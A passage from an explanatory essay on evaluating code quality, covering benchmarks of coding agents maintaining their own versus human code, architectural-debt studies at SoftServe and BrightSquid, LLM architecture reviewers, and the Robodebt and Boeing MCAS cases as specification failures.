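The success rate fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but some of the changes are very weak evidence. FeatBench has only 16 tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points there is a single task, and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points is two. GLM's loss of 13.1 points on SWE-bench Pro is much better evidence because it amounts to 34 of 259 tasks.

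The pattern is clearer in the full results, which include problems that only some of the models could use. In 454 cases the agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other, and in 64.3% of these it succeeded from the human code. If the two kinds of code were equally good, the split should have been about even. Overall, the agent succeeded in roughly 1,360 of about 2,560 attempts on human code and roughly 1,230 of about 2,560 on agent code, a gap of about five percentage points.

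The loss also depended on the type of work. Averaged over the four models, it was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring. Refactoring requires understanding how the existing code fits together, so the quality of that code plausibly matters more for this work.

### What predicted the failures

Patel and colleagues then looked for features that separated the cases where only the human code led to success from those where only the agent code did. They fitted a logistic regression to 405 of these cases. The regression gives each feature an odds ratio, the factor by which a one-unit increase in the feature multiplies the odds that the human code was the one that led to success. A ratio of 1 means that the odds don't change with the feature.

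Four of the features were differences in static metrics between the agent's version and the human one: cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code), cognitive complexity (which penalises nesting), Halstead volume (based on the number of operators and operands) and the number of executable statements. Their odds ratios were between 0.92 and 1.03, so none helped to predict which version won. However, the estimates are imprecise. The interval for cyclomatic complexity runs from 0.53 to 1.61, which is consistent with a moderate effect in either direction.

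A change in how the code checked inputs or handled errors was a better predictor. When the agent's version differed from the original in this way, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.83 times as high. This would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

In the library program, for instance, the human's version might stop with an error when a return date is missing, while the agent's version uses today's date without reporting an error. The existing tests never leave out a date, so both versions pass. Later the board asks for a list of all loans with missing dates. A programmer who builds the list by catching the error will succeed with the human's version but get an empty list from the agent's.

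The two versions in this example already behaved differently, which a run without a return date would have revealed. Part of the CodeThread gap may therefore come from differences in behaviour that better tests could have exposed, rather than from code that is harder to understand or change.

Differences between the human's and the agent's code may explain only a small part of the gap in results. Patel and colleagues used a language model to trace 262 cases where the human code did better and the agent's version differed from it in more than style or formatting. The difference was still there after the follow-on task in 86% of them, but the model linked it to the failing test in only 54 cases, or 20.6%. In 74.4%, the test failed for some other reason, which the researchers did not identify. The regression as a whole also explained little of the variation.

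Two other features, neither of them a property of the inherited code, were statistically significant. The human code tended to win on easier problems. It also tended to win when the agent wrote more lines for the follow-on task on top of agent code than on top of human code, though the extra lines may be a symptom of the agent's difficulties rather than their cause.

### Inherited failures and inherited code

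Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, studied longer sequences of changes. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three real changes from a project's history, in their original order. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice each, starting once from the developers' code and once from the code it produced itself in the earlier tasks.

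Before using an episode, Pan and colleagues applied the developers' own changes in order and checked that the tests for earlier tasks kept passing. They dropped a test only if the developers had later deliberately changed the behaviour it checked. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's sequence, the agent's code is responsible. The agents never saw these tests.

Five coding systems, each running with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of results. Pan and colleagues scored them in two ways. The first score measures only whether the agent solved the new task, while the second also requires the tests from all earlier tasks to pass. The table shows the change in percentage points when the agent started from its own earlier code.

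| Condition of the agent's earlier code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| Passes earlier tests and does not already solve the new task | 619 | −1.1 | +2.7 |

The average loss of 5.6 points on the new task is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95% interval is 4.1 to 7.2 points, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code. On the first task of each episode, where both starting points were identical, the results differed by 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

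Most of the damage came from earlier tasks that the agents had failed. In two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's code was already failing earlier tests when the new task began, and the agents finished with all tests passing in only 1.9% of these cases. The scoring partly explains that low figure, since nobody had asked the agents to repair the old faults and they could not see the tests. But the agents were also 7.6 percentage points less likely to solve the new task in these cases.

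For example, in python-unidiff, a library for reading lists of changes to files, the agent had to add a function that accepted the text as a single string. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the string into lines, and it failed the hidden tests. For the next task, the agent copied the faulty method into another part of the library and failed again. When it started that task from the developers' code instead, it copied their correct method and succeeded.

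When the agent's code passed all earlier tests and did not already solve the new task, the disadvantage disappeared. On the stricter score, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (interval −0.5 to +6.1). On the new task alone, they did 1.1 points worse (interval −3.8 to +1.6). Both intervals include zero, so both results are compatible with no difference.

Pan and colleagues also found that none of the properties they tested of the agent's earlier change, such as its length or complexity, predicted trouble with the next task. But the agent failed on its own code and succeeded on the developers' in only 36 cases, too few to reveal any but a strong relationship. Lower cognitive complexity was associated with the opposite outcome, success on the agent's code alone, but this was one of 24 relationships they examined, so it may be a coincidence.

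The tests missed a flaw in the agent's work on parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules for recurring jobs. The agent had to make the library work with a new version of Python, which no longer included the xrange function. The developers had defined xrange once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the function that the task used. Both solutions passed the tests for this task and the next. The project's later code used xrange elsewhere in the file, and on the third task 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version because xrange was undefined.

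The agent's repair has the same weakness as the six copies of the fee rule, because it deals with each use separately. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, though, because the later code came from the project's history, and the developers who wrote it could rely on a definition they knew existed. They might have written it differently in a project built on the agent's repair.

### Why the two studies disagree

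CodeThread's full results show a loss of about five points, which is close to SWE-Maintain's average loss of 5.6, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. All the agent code in CodeThread had passed the existing tests, so the fair comparison is with the 619 pairs in SWE-Maintain where the agent code had also passed them. Neither of the intervals for those pairs includes a loss of five points.

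The size of the follow-on tasks may account for some of the difference. In CodeThread, the human solutions changed an average of three files and six functions, and on SWE-bench Pro they changed five files and eleven functions. SWE-Maintain's typical task changed one file and 17 lines, in a project with a median of 1,744 lines of Python. An agent can read all of a project that size, so untidy code will not slow it down much.

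The later tasks also differed in how much they involved the agent's earlier code. CodeThread has agents rewrite functions that are involved in the follow-on problem. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks were functionally independent of the earlier ones, and 78 did not touch any file that the developers had changed earlier in the episode. If a later task doesn't involve the agent's earlier code, the quality of that code can hardly affect the result.

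SWE-Maintain's 619 pairs come only from the third of cases in which the agents had kept every earlier test passing, and these probably included the easier projects. The comparison is fair for those projects because each pair compares the same task from two starting points. But it can't show what happens in harder projects, where agents seldom kept all the earlier tests passing.

CodeThread gave the agents more help with the first task. They received a description of each missing function, often with step-by-step instructions taken from the original, and had to keep its name and parameters. This made it easier to produce two versions that pass the same tests, but it left the agents few decisions about structure, so the experiment could hardly have produced a program with the fee rule in six places. The static metrics may have failed to explain the gap partly because the two versions were so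 similar in structure.

The strength of the tests could affect the results in either direction. A test suite that checked error handling closely would have removed many of the altered versions from CodeThread before the follow-on task began, and the gap might have shrunk. The models also differed. SWE-Maintain used GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which are newer than the OpenAI model in CodeThread. Even within CodeThread, GPT-5 lost almost nothing on the three SWE-bench benchmarks, while GLM lost a lot. Separating these explanations would require running the same models on both sets of tasks.

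Pan and colleagues advise software teams to protect later maintenance by keeping the old tests passing, rather than by reviewing agent code for style or structural drift. Their data strongly support keeping the old tests passing. The advice against relying on review goes too far, because it rests on small changes to mostly small projects, and the CodeThread results suggest that larger changes may be affected even when the old tests pass.

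### One future and one kind of successor

Each follow-on task tests only one of the changes that the code might later need. In the library example, a critic would choose a rise in the fee, and a defender would choose larger type on the reminder letters, which the six copies would not affect. SWE-Maintain avoids hand-picked tasks by using changes that the developers made, although different code might have led them to make different changes.

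The sequences are also short. CodeThread has one follow-on task and SWE-Maintain has two, while a program may go through thousands of changes in its lifetime. In SWE-Maintain the average loss on the new task grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third, but two measurements are too few to establish a trend. SlopCodeBench, another benchmark from 2026, has agents modify the same codebase over many rounds, but according to Patel and colleagues it does not compare the result with human code.

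AI agents also differ from human maintainers, so code that suits one may not suit the other. An agent can search the whole library program for "0.20" in a second and find all six copies, while a person might forget the one in the reminder letters. But a person who has worked on the program for years knows why the rule is there, while the agents in SWE-Maintain began each task in a new session with no memory of the last. Patel and colleagues did not test people building on agent code because they would have had to recruit too many developers. The maintainers in METR's study, who objected to the quality of patches that had passed their tests, may therefore be right that such code is harder for people to read, even if agents cope well with it.

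A follow-on task suits a judge who can't read code, because anyone can repeat it and count the failures. But a single failure proves little. Among SWE-Maintain's 619 pairs, the agent succeeded only on its own code in 53 cases and only on the developers' code in 36, so a critic could support either side by picking one pair. A researcher needs nearly 400 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 50%.

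Fewer attempts may be enough when the judge can see why the task failed. In parse_crontab, the error message shows which definition is missing, and the judge can check that the developers' version has it and the agent's does not. The critic still has to show that later changes were likely to need that definition. The best evidence for this is usually the project's change history.

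## Finding architectural debt in dependency structure and change history

A change history records which files programmers changed together and which changes fixed bugs. Researchers combine it with a map of the dependencies between files to look for architectural debt, the extra future work caused by how the parts of a system depend on one another. A reviewer who reads every file one at a time can still miss this debt, because it lies in the pattern of connections between files. Tests don't reveal it either, just as they don't reveal the six copies of the fee rule.

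### A matrix for five modules

Suppose the library's software has five modules. Loans looks up books in Catalogue, Fees gets due dates from Loans, Letters gets the amounts owed from Fees, and Website searches Catalogue. Some years ago a programmer wanted to shorten long titles on the catalogue screen and made Catalogue call a routine in Letters that already did this. Each module now depends directly on only one other, and none of them looks complicated.

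A design structure matrix lists the modules in the same order down the side and across the top. A mark in a cell means the row's module depends on the column's module. In the matrix below, D stands for a direct dependency, I for an indirect one that runs through other modules, and S for a module's dependence on itself. A dagger marks the dependencies that disappear if Catalogue stops calling Letters.

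| | Catalogue | Loans | Fees | Letters | Website |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | S | I† | I† | D† | |
| Loans | D | S | I† | I† | |
| Fees | I | D | S | I† | |
| Letters | I | I | D | S | |
| Website | D | I† | I† | I† | S |

Nayebi, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *A Longitudinal Study of Identifying and Paying Down Architecture Debt*, describe propagation cost, which is the number of marked cells, including those for indirect dependencies, divided by the total number of cells. Here it is 21/25, or 84%. Moving the title routine into Catalogue would remove nine marks and lower the propagation cost to 12/25, or 48%. Letters would then call Catalogue directly instead of indirectly, so its row would keep the same number of marks. Without the diagonal, the figures are 16/20 (80%) before the move and 7/20 (35%) after.

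One dependency had such a large effect because it completed a loop. Catalogue depended on Letters, Letters on Fees, Fees on Loans, and Loans on Catalogue, so a change to any of the four could affect the other three and the website. A programmer who adapted the title routine to a new size of envelope could break the search page. Sosa, Mihm and Browning (2013) found that such cycles affect the number of defects in a product about as strongly as modularity (the division of the product into independent parts), and that the two effects are separate.

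Propagation cost measures how far a change could spread, which may be much further than changes usually spread. The matrix also omits connections that do not appear in the code. For instance, it would show no link between the six files that contain the fee rule, because they don't refer to one another, but the change history would show programmers altering them together. Ajienka and Capiluppi (2017) found that some pairs of classes in open-source projects changed together without any structural dependency.

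### SoftServe's web portal

In *A Case Study in Locating the Architectural Roots of Technical Debt*, Kazman, Cai and colleagues (2015) combined dependency structure and change history in one matrix. They studied a web portal that SoftServe, a software outsourcing company, had taken over from another firm almost two years earlier. The portal had 797 source files and six full-time developers. Its records for July 2012 to May 2014 contained 3,262 commits (saved sets of changes) and 1,079 bug reports.

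Each cell of the matrix showed any dependency in the code and the number of times the two files had changed together. One pair of files had no dependency but had changed together 16 times. The analysis then had four steps:

1. The researchers listed the 55 files with more than two bug fixes and the 63 files that had changed at least ten times.
2. Their tool, Titan, grouped files around key interfaces and base classes, on which many other files depend, and picked the groups that contained most of the listed files.
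3. Within these groups, they looked for interfaces that kept changing along with the files that used them, files in separate modules that kept changing together, and faulty inheritance, such as a parent class that depended on its own subclass.
4. They showed SoftServe's architects six suspect sets of files and asked whether each was a real problem.

One group, built around a file called Pear.java in the paper, contained 17% of the portal's files but 36 of the 55 bug-prone files and 41 of the 63 frequently changed ones. Six groups together covered 89% of the bug-prone files, which is less impressive given that they also contained 44% of the portal's files.

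The architects confirmed five of the six suspect sets and planned to refactor the three largest. Two of these, with 26 and 52 files, involved unstable interfaces. The other consisted of 27 files that kept changing together, although only 13 of the 729 cells in their matrix showed a dependency in the code. The architect traced this pattern to a poor design decision and said the company's other tools could not have detected it.

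The architects' agreement is useful evidence because they knew the system and already had a vague sense that some areas were hard to maintain. But Kazman and colleagues showed them only suspect files. METR mixed human-written patches with the AI-written ones to see how often reviewers rejected good work. Including a few sound groups of files here would have shown how often the architects judged good code to be flawed.

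Kazman and colleagues also compared the 95 files in their six sets with 98 files that a standard tool picked for their length, complexity or duplicated lines. The 95 files included 53% of the bug-prone files, and the 98 included 33%. This comparison favours Titan, because it had used the same bug history to choose the sets. A fair test would count bugs that appeared after the sets were chosen.

### Turning the matrix into a forecast

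SoftServe's managers had to decide whether to pay for the refactoring. Kazman and colleagues argue that managers often lack the technical skill to assess an architect's reasons but do understand cost and schedule. The researchers therefore expressed the evidence in person-months.

They began with all the files in the three groups that contained the main problems. These 291 files made up 37% of the portal. A file in two groups counted as half a file in each. Over the previous year, these groups had accounted for 89% of the portal's 265 defects and 1,498 of its 2,332 changes.

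Kazman and colleagues then assumed that refactoring would bring these files down to the portal's average of 0.33 defects, 2.9 changes and about 170 changed lines per file per year. The developers would then write 24,808 fewer lines a year. At the company's average productivity, which works out at 600 lines per person-month, that would save 41.35 person-months a year. The chief architect estimated that the refactoring would take 14 person-months, so the developers would save as much effort as they had spent on it in about four months.

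The paper calls this a 295% return in the first year, but that figure is the saving divided by the cost (41.35/14). After subtracting the cost, the return is 195%. Kazman and colleagues argue that the investment would still be excellent if their estimate were ten times too high, because the same calculation would give a 30% return. But SoftServe would then save about 4.1 person-months a year and need more than three years to recover the 14 it had spent.

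They consider the assumption about averages conservative, because the flawed files raise the average. This is a good argument if bad design caused all the extra work. But if customers kept asking for new features in that part of the portal, the files would need more work than average even after a good redesign. The researchers had also picked the files for their poor record, so some would probably have improved without refactoring.

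SoftServe's managers approved the work immediately. The forecast gave them a number they could understand, but it depended on an assumption they could not easily check.

### Busy files and badly designed files

If a library board revises its policy every month, programmers will have to keep changing the Fees module. The module may be well designed and still have more bugs than any other, because every change is another chance to make a mistake. Kazman and colleagues acknowledge that some files have many bugs because their subject matter is complex.

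We can test this explanation by comparing defects per change. SoftServe's three groups had about 236 defects and 1,498 changes, or 16 defects per 100 changes. The rest of the portal had about 29 defects and 834 changes, or 3.5 per 100. If the files in the groups had more defects only because they changed more often, the two rates should have been similar. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers chose the groups partly for their bugs. It also can't show whether these files handled the hardest tasks.

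Researchers can rule out some alternative explanations with statistical controls. In *Technical debt and system architecture*, MacCormack and Sturtevant (2016) examine how coupling, the degree to which components depend on one another, affects defect-related activity. In related research, *Technical Debt in Large Systems*, Sturtevant (2013) collected data on each file's size, complexity, age, and direct and indirect dependencies, and on the type of each change. With such data, researchers can compare files of similar size and age that differ in coupling. If the highly coupled files still need more bug fixes, size and age cannot be the reason.

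These controls cannot show that coupling causes the bugs. Central files may have more bugs because they implement the most difficult rules, and neither length nor branching complexity measures that difficulty well. Bugs may also cause coupling, since a programmer who fixes one in a hurry may add a dependency.

Controlling for the number of changes can even hide the flaw. The main harm of having copies of the fee rule in six files is the extra changes they cause, and a researcher who compares those files only with others that change equally often will leave out that harm.

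*Identifying and Quantifying Architectural Debt* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2016) found that the five largest debts in each of seven open-source projects covered 8% to 25% of the error-prone files but took up 20% to 61% of the maintenance effort. However, a busy, well-designed core could also concentrate maintenance work. *The Relationship between Evolutionary Coupling and Defects in Large Industrial Software* (2017) found that files' tendency to change together was less likely to be related to defects in parts of the software with fewer files and fewer contributors, so a critic can't assume that the same pattern means the same thing everywhere.

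### Before and after a refactoring at BrightSquid

A more direct test is to change the design and measure the results. Nayebi and colleagues did this at BrightSquid, a company that makes secure messaging software for doctors and dentists. BrightSquid refactored its main platform between 8 January and 1 March 2018, and the researchers compared the six months before with the six months after.

The average time to fix a bug fell from 10.7 days to 7.3, and the average number of lines changed per bug fell from 102 to 34. In files where the refactoring had removed certain structural flaws, the average time to close an issue fell by 72%, though this is based on only 13 issues after the refactoring and 51 before.

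The platform also shrank from 1,713 files to 711, but its propagation cost stayed at 6%. Propagation cost is a percentage of all files, so it doesn't show that the number of dependencies per file fell. At 6%, a file depended directly or indirectly on about 103 files on average before the refactoring and about 43 afterwards.

The number of files involved in each type of flaw fell sharply, but much of the fall came from the platform getting smaller. The percentages in the table, calculated from the published counts, allow for the change in size. A "crossing" is a file that depends on many others, has many others depending on it, and often changes along with them.

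| Flaw | Files involved before | Files involved after |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles between files | 71 (4%) | 26 (4%) |
| Faulty inheritance | 222 (13%) | 102 (14%) |
| Cycles between packages | 242 (14%) | 94 (13%) |
| Unstable interfaces | 471 (27%) | 59 (8%) |
| Crossings | 387 (23%) | 47 (7%) |

Only unstable interfaces and crossings became much rarer relative to the size of the platform. For example, User.java had been at the centre of a crossing with 106 other files, and afterwards it had links to only 35. The definitions of both flaws depend on how often files change together, so the improvement may partly reflect what the developers happened to work on in those months.

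BrightSquid changed too many things at once for anyone to attribute the faster bug fixing to better architecture alone. During the refactoring it also removed obsolete features and added new ones, and only about 28% of the working time went into removing architectural debt. Builds became 83% faster, which would shorten bug fixing by itself. New bug reports rose from 157 to 310, which the company's architect attributed to the new features. If bugs in new features were easier to fix than bugs in old code, the average fixing time would have fallen anyway. Nayebi and colleagues say they cannot make strict claims about causation, but argue that the measurements and interviews together point to a benefit.

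The interviews add less support than they seem to. All four employees agreed that BrightSquid fixed a larger share of its change requests after the refactoring, but according to the published counts, the share fell from 86% (583 of 680 issues) to 77% (653 of 843).

Some of the file groups that contained most of the bugs before the refactoring still did afterwards. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that the nature of the application may explain this, which fits the idea that some files simply change often.

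BrightSquid's staff already knew about most of the problems, and product plans influenced the choice of what to refactor more than the researchers' report did. But management agreed to pay for the work because of the report. Staff said that without it they would probably have dealt with the debt piecemeal over a longer period.

### AI reviewers of architecture

Some projects write down their architectural choices in short documents called architectural decision records, which let a reviewer compare the code with a stated rule instead of arguing about good design. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, tested four small open models on 1,317 decisions from open-source projects. For each decision, one model judged whether the code followed it, violated it or could not settle the question, and the other three then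 agreed or disagreed with that judgment.

On average, 83% of the pairs of models gave the same answer. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both figures overstate how much the models would agree if they answered independently, because the other three were shown the first model's answer before giving their own.

The researchers checked the models' answers by hand for a sample of 305 decisions. The first model recognised every decision that the code followed, 88% of the violations and 69% of the cases that could not be settled from the code. All four models had higher F1 scores for compliance than for violations. F1 combines the share of a model's reports that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Mistral-Nemo was the weakest at detecting violations, and about a quarter of those it reported were wrong.

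A reported violation could also mean either that the code contradicts the decision or that the model found no trace of it, because Su and colleagues told the models to count both. By default, the models received only five snippets from projects with more than 28,000 lines of code, so the search might have missed the right file. A judge should therefore ask for the lines that contradict the decision. Even those lines may not be enough when the decision concerns how to deploy the software, the area that accounted for 42% of the cases in which models made mistakes.

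Without a written decision, an AI reviewer has to find the bad dependency itself. Saad, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Evaluation of Software Design Capabilities of Large Language Models of Code*, tested three DeepSeek-R1 models on this task. They rewrote Java classes that received their components from outside so that the classes created specific components themselves, which couples the classes more tightly. In the easiest version, a model only had to confirm or deny a statement about the code, while in the hardest it had to find the coupled classes from the code alone.

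The largest model's F1 score fell from about 0.9 under the best conditions to about 0.6 when it had to find the coupling without help. Adding irrelevant classes reduced this to 0.27. On cohesion, or how closely the parts of a single class belong together, the same model scored 0.825 under the best conditions. Adding irrelevant methods hardly affected the models' cohesion scores as long as the prompt gave them some guidance.

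Irrelevant classes may have made coupling so much harder to find partly because there are so many possible connections. SoftServe's 797 files form more than 317,000 pairs, and an unaided reviewer has to decide which to examine. An ordinary program can list the direct dependencies and count how often each pair of files changed together. An AI critic would probably do better if it started from those results and examined one suspicious pair at a time, which is closer to the task that Saad's largest model did well.

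## Robodebt: a program that did what its specification said

A program can have a tidy structure and few recorded changes and still carry out the wrong rule. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from people it believed had under-reported their wages. The program calculated many of these debts as its designers intended, but the rule they had given it was unlawful.

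A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview. The government wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts, including A$746 million that it refunded to about 381,000 people. It had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

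### Twenty-six equal fortnights

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what that person earns in each fortnight. The tax office had only the wages that employers reported for a whole year, or for whatever period of work they chose to state. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, turned annual wages into debts:

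1. It took a person's wages for the year from the tax office's records.
2. It spread them evenly over the fortnights.
3. It compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the averaged figure was higher, it invited the person to show that the difference had another explanation.
5. If the person failed to do so, it treated the averaged figure as real income and demanded repayment.

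Before Robodebt, Human Services compared tax and welfare records only to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to investigate. The staff contacted the person and, if necessary, the employer. They used averaging in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. Under Robodebt, averaging became the default, and by late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week.

Take an invented case. A woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, at A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she has no income. Her employer gives the tax office the whole year as her period of work. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. With a fortnightly income of y, the benefit is:

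b(y) = max(0, 600 − 0.5 × max(0, y − 100))

Her income while on benefit was zero, so she was entitled to the A$600 a fortnight she received and owes nothing. The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. At that income the benefit would be A$150, so the program finds an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. Human Services also added a 10% penalty to many debts, which would bring hers to A$6,435.

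A tester who calculates the expected value from the specification will also divide by 26 and get A$5,850, so the test passes. As with the library's Christmas fee, the oracle accepts the wrong result. A tester who used the recipient's payslips instead would expect zero, and the same run would fail.

Better programming could not have fixed this. Suppose a man earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for the same 13 fortnights and falsely reported no income. He does owe A$5,850. His annual wages, his employer's dates and his reports are the same as the woman's, so any program that receives only this information must give both the same answer, which will be wrong for at least one of them. To get both answers right, somebody has to find out what each person earned in each fortnight.

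Averaging can also produce a debt that is too small. If a man on benefit earns nothing one fortnight and A$200 the next, his average is A$100, and the program finds that he was entitled to the full A$600 both times, although he was entitled to only A$550 in the second fortnight. Averaging is reliably right only for people whose income is the same every fortnight. Professor Whiteford, who analysed the government's data for the royal commission, found that almost no benefit recipients with an income had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. On Austaxpolicy, he gave students as an example, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

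### The advice of 2014

Government officials raised legal objections to averaging before the program existed. In June 2014 a director at Human Services argued in a minute that the Social Security Act allowed averaging and that only departmental policy prevented it. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, disagreed. On 7 November one of its policy officers, David Mason, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation", that the debts could be wrong, and that he could not see how anyone would defend them in a tribunal or court. On 18 December an in-house lawyer gave more cautious formal advice, a single sentence stating that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

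Social Services did not tell Human Services about this advice before Christmas. Two of its officials told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that when they first heard the proposal they had found it laughable, or so bad it made them want to swear, but they had not said so to Human Services. A manager wrote to his colleagues in November that they would take the idea "off the table". SBS reported that another official later told the royal commission the advice should have ended the proposal immediately.

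Human Services consulted its own lawyers in January 2015, but it did not ask whether averaging was lawful. Its closest question was whether it could apply the result automatically when somebody failed to respond. The lawyers answered the questions it asked and did not address averaging.

The objection probably reached Human Services in the middle of that month. In February its officials told two ministers that Social Services believed the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services, agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. But the proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required. The committee approved the proposal on 25 March 2015 without the evidence it needed to judge the scheme. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark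 Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials during the preparation of the proposal.

Human Services also had figures that might have prompted questions. In November 2014 its staff tried averaging on tax and welfare records for 2010–11 and found an overpayment in 94% of cases. A high rate was to be expected because they had chosen records that already showed a discrepancy, but they could not tell from the calculation how many of the overpayments were real. In December they noted that averaging increased debts by 13.06% over three years of records, which suggests that it gave different debts from the method it was to replace. Individual debts could be wrong by more than this, because the 13.06% is a net figure in which debts that were too small partly offset debts that were too large. The staff listed it among the assumptions accompanying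 the draft budget proposal.

### Complaints and the Ombudsman

In the 2015 pilots, Human Services heard back from only about 40% of the people it wrote to, so it could expect to use averaging on most people once the scheme was automatic. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme.

By then, the newspapers had reported on many people who could prove that their debts were wrong. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to the minister in December to explain how averaging caused the errors. Each person with a full set of payslips had a counterexample that anyone could check by repeating the calculation and comparing it with the payslips.

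These counterexamples did not stop the scheme, because the department could treat each one as a case where the person had not yet supplied the right information. It was in effect claiming that people owed the averaged amount unless they showed otherwise, and payslips that disproved one debt did not refute that claim. The dispute was about whether the law allowed the department to presume a debt and leave the person to disprove it, often with payslips from several years earlier.

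The program also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Human Services could fix these bugs without giving up averaging, and in January 2017 it paused the scheme to make improvements. That month, one of its lawyers, Mark Gladman, told a colleague that the legal argument for averaging was "weak", according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

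The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, was meanwhile examining whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services gave him new advice from an in-house lawyer that the department could rely on averaging "as a last resort". The lawyer cited no legislation or case in support. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials also gave him the 2014 advice. They said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the figures, and that this had settled the earlier concerns.

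The explanation was false. The royal commission pointed out that the proposal had always included the opportunity to correct the figures, which appears in a draft from December 2014. The Ombudsman could have discovered this from one dated document, without settling the legal question. The royal commission found that officials had deliberately withheld the instructions behind the 2014 advice, which would have exposed the falsehood. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

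Much like a judge in consultancy, the Ombudsman had nobody arguing the other side. An opponent with access to the departments' files could have pointed to the draft.

In April 2017 he reported that the scheme had many technical problems, but that its business rules accurately captured the legal requirements and its debts were accurate given the information available. By that standard, the invented woman's debt of A$5,850 is accurate, because her payslips were not among the information available. Ministers and officials then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

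### Tribunals and the Federal Court

On appeal, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove what somebody had earned. This reasoning applied to every debt based only on averaging, but Human Services recalculated only the debts in those cases and kept using averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal to a higher level of the tribunal, which could have given a more authoritative ruling. Few outsiders could notice the pattern, because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

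In 2018 one of these decisions, together with an article by a former tribunal member, prompted Social Services to consult an outside law firm. In August the firm sent draft advice that the law did not permit using averaged tax data to decide what benefit a person was entitled to. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court ruled on averaging. It also asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for his opinion. He advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had stated. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, and accepted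 a court declaration to the same effect. In November it announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging.

The argument that prevailed was essentially the one in Mason's email from five years earlier. The failing cases had shown how much harm the scheme was doing and had led people to go to court, but the legal evidence had hardly changed. The department could set aside a policy officer's email, an unfinished draft and a series of unpublished decisions, but not a declaration by the Federal Court.

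A class action against the government ended in 2020 with a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. The claimants appealed after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reported that the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million if the courts approved. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four people it investigated, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It referred no one for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

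The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that would make such evidence harder to overlook. It said officials should attach to a budget proposal any advice on whether it needs new legislation, and the tribunal's successor should publish significant first-level decisions. Departments should also make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. A lawyer who saw a rule that divides annual wages by the number of fortnights could compare it with the Act without running the program.

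### The simulator run that Boeing did not make

MCAS, a flight-control function on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, also largely followed its specification. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a false reading from that sensor could activate it. This happened before two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, in which 346 people died.

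Unlike Robodebt's flaw, this one could have been recognized in a test run without legal expertise. The run required a simulator, a failed sensor and pilots who reacted as an ordinary crew would.

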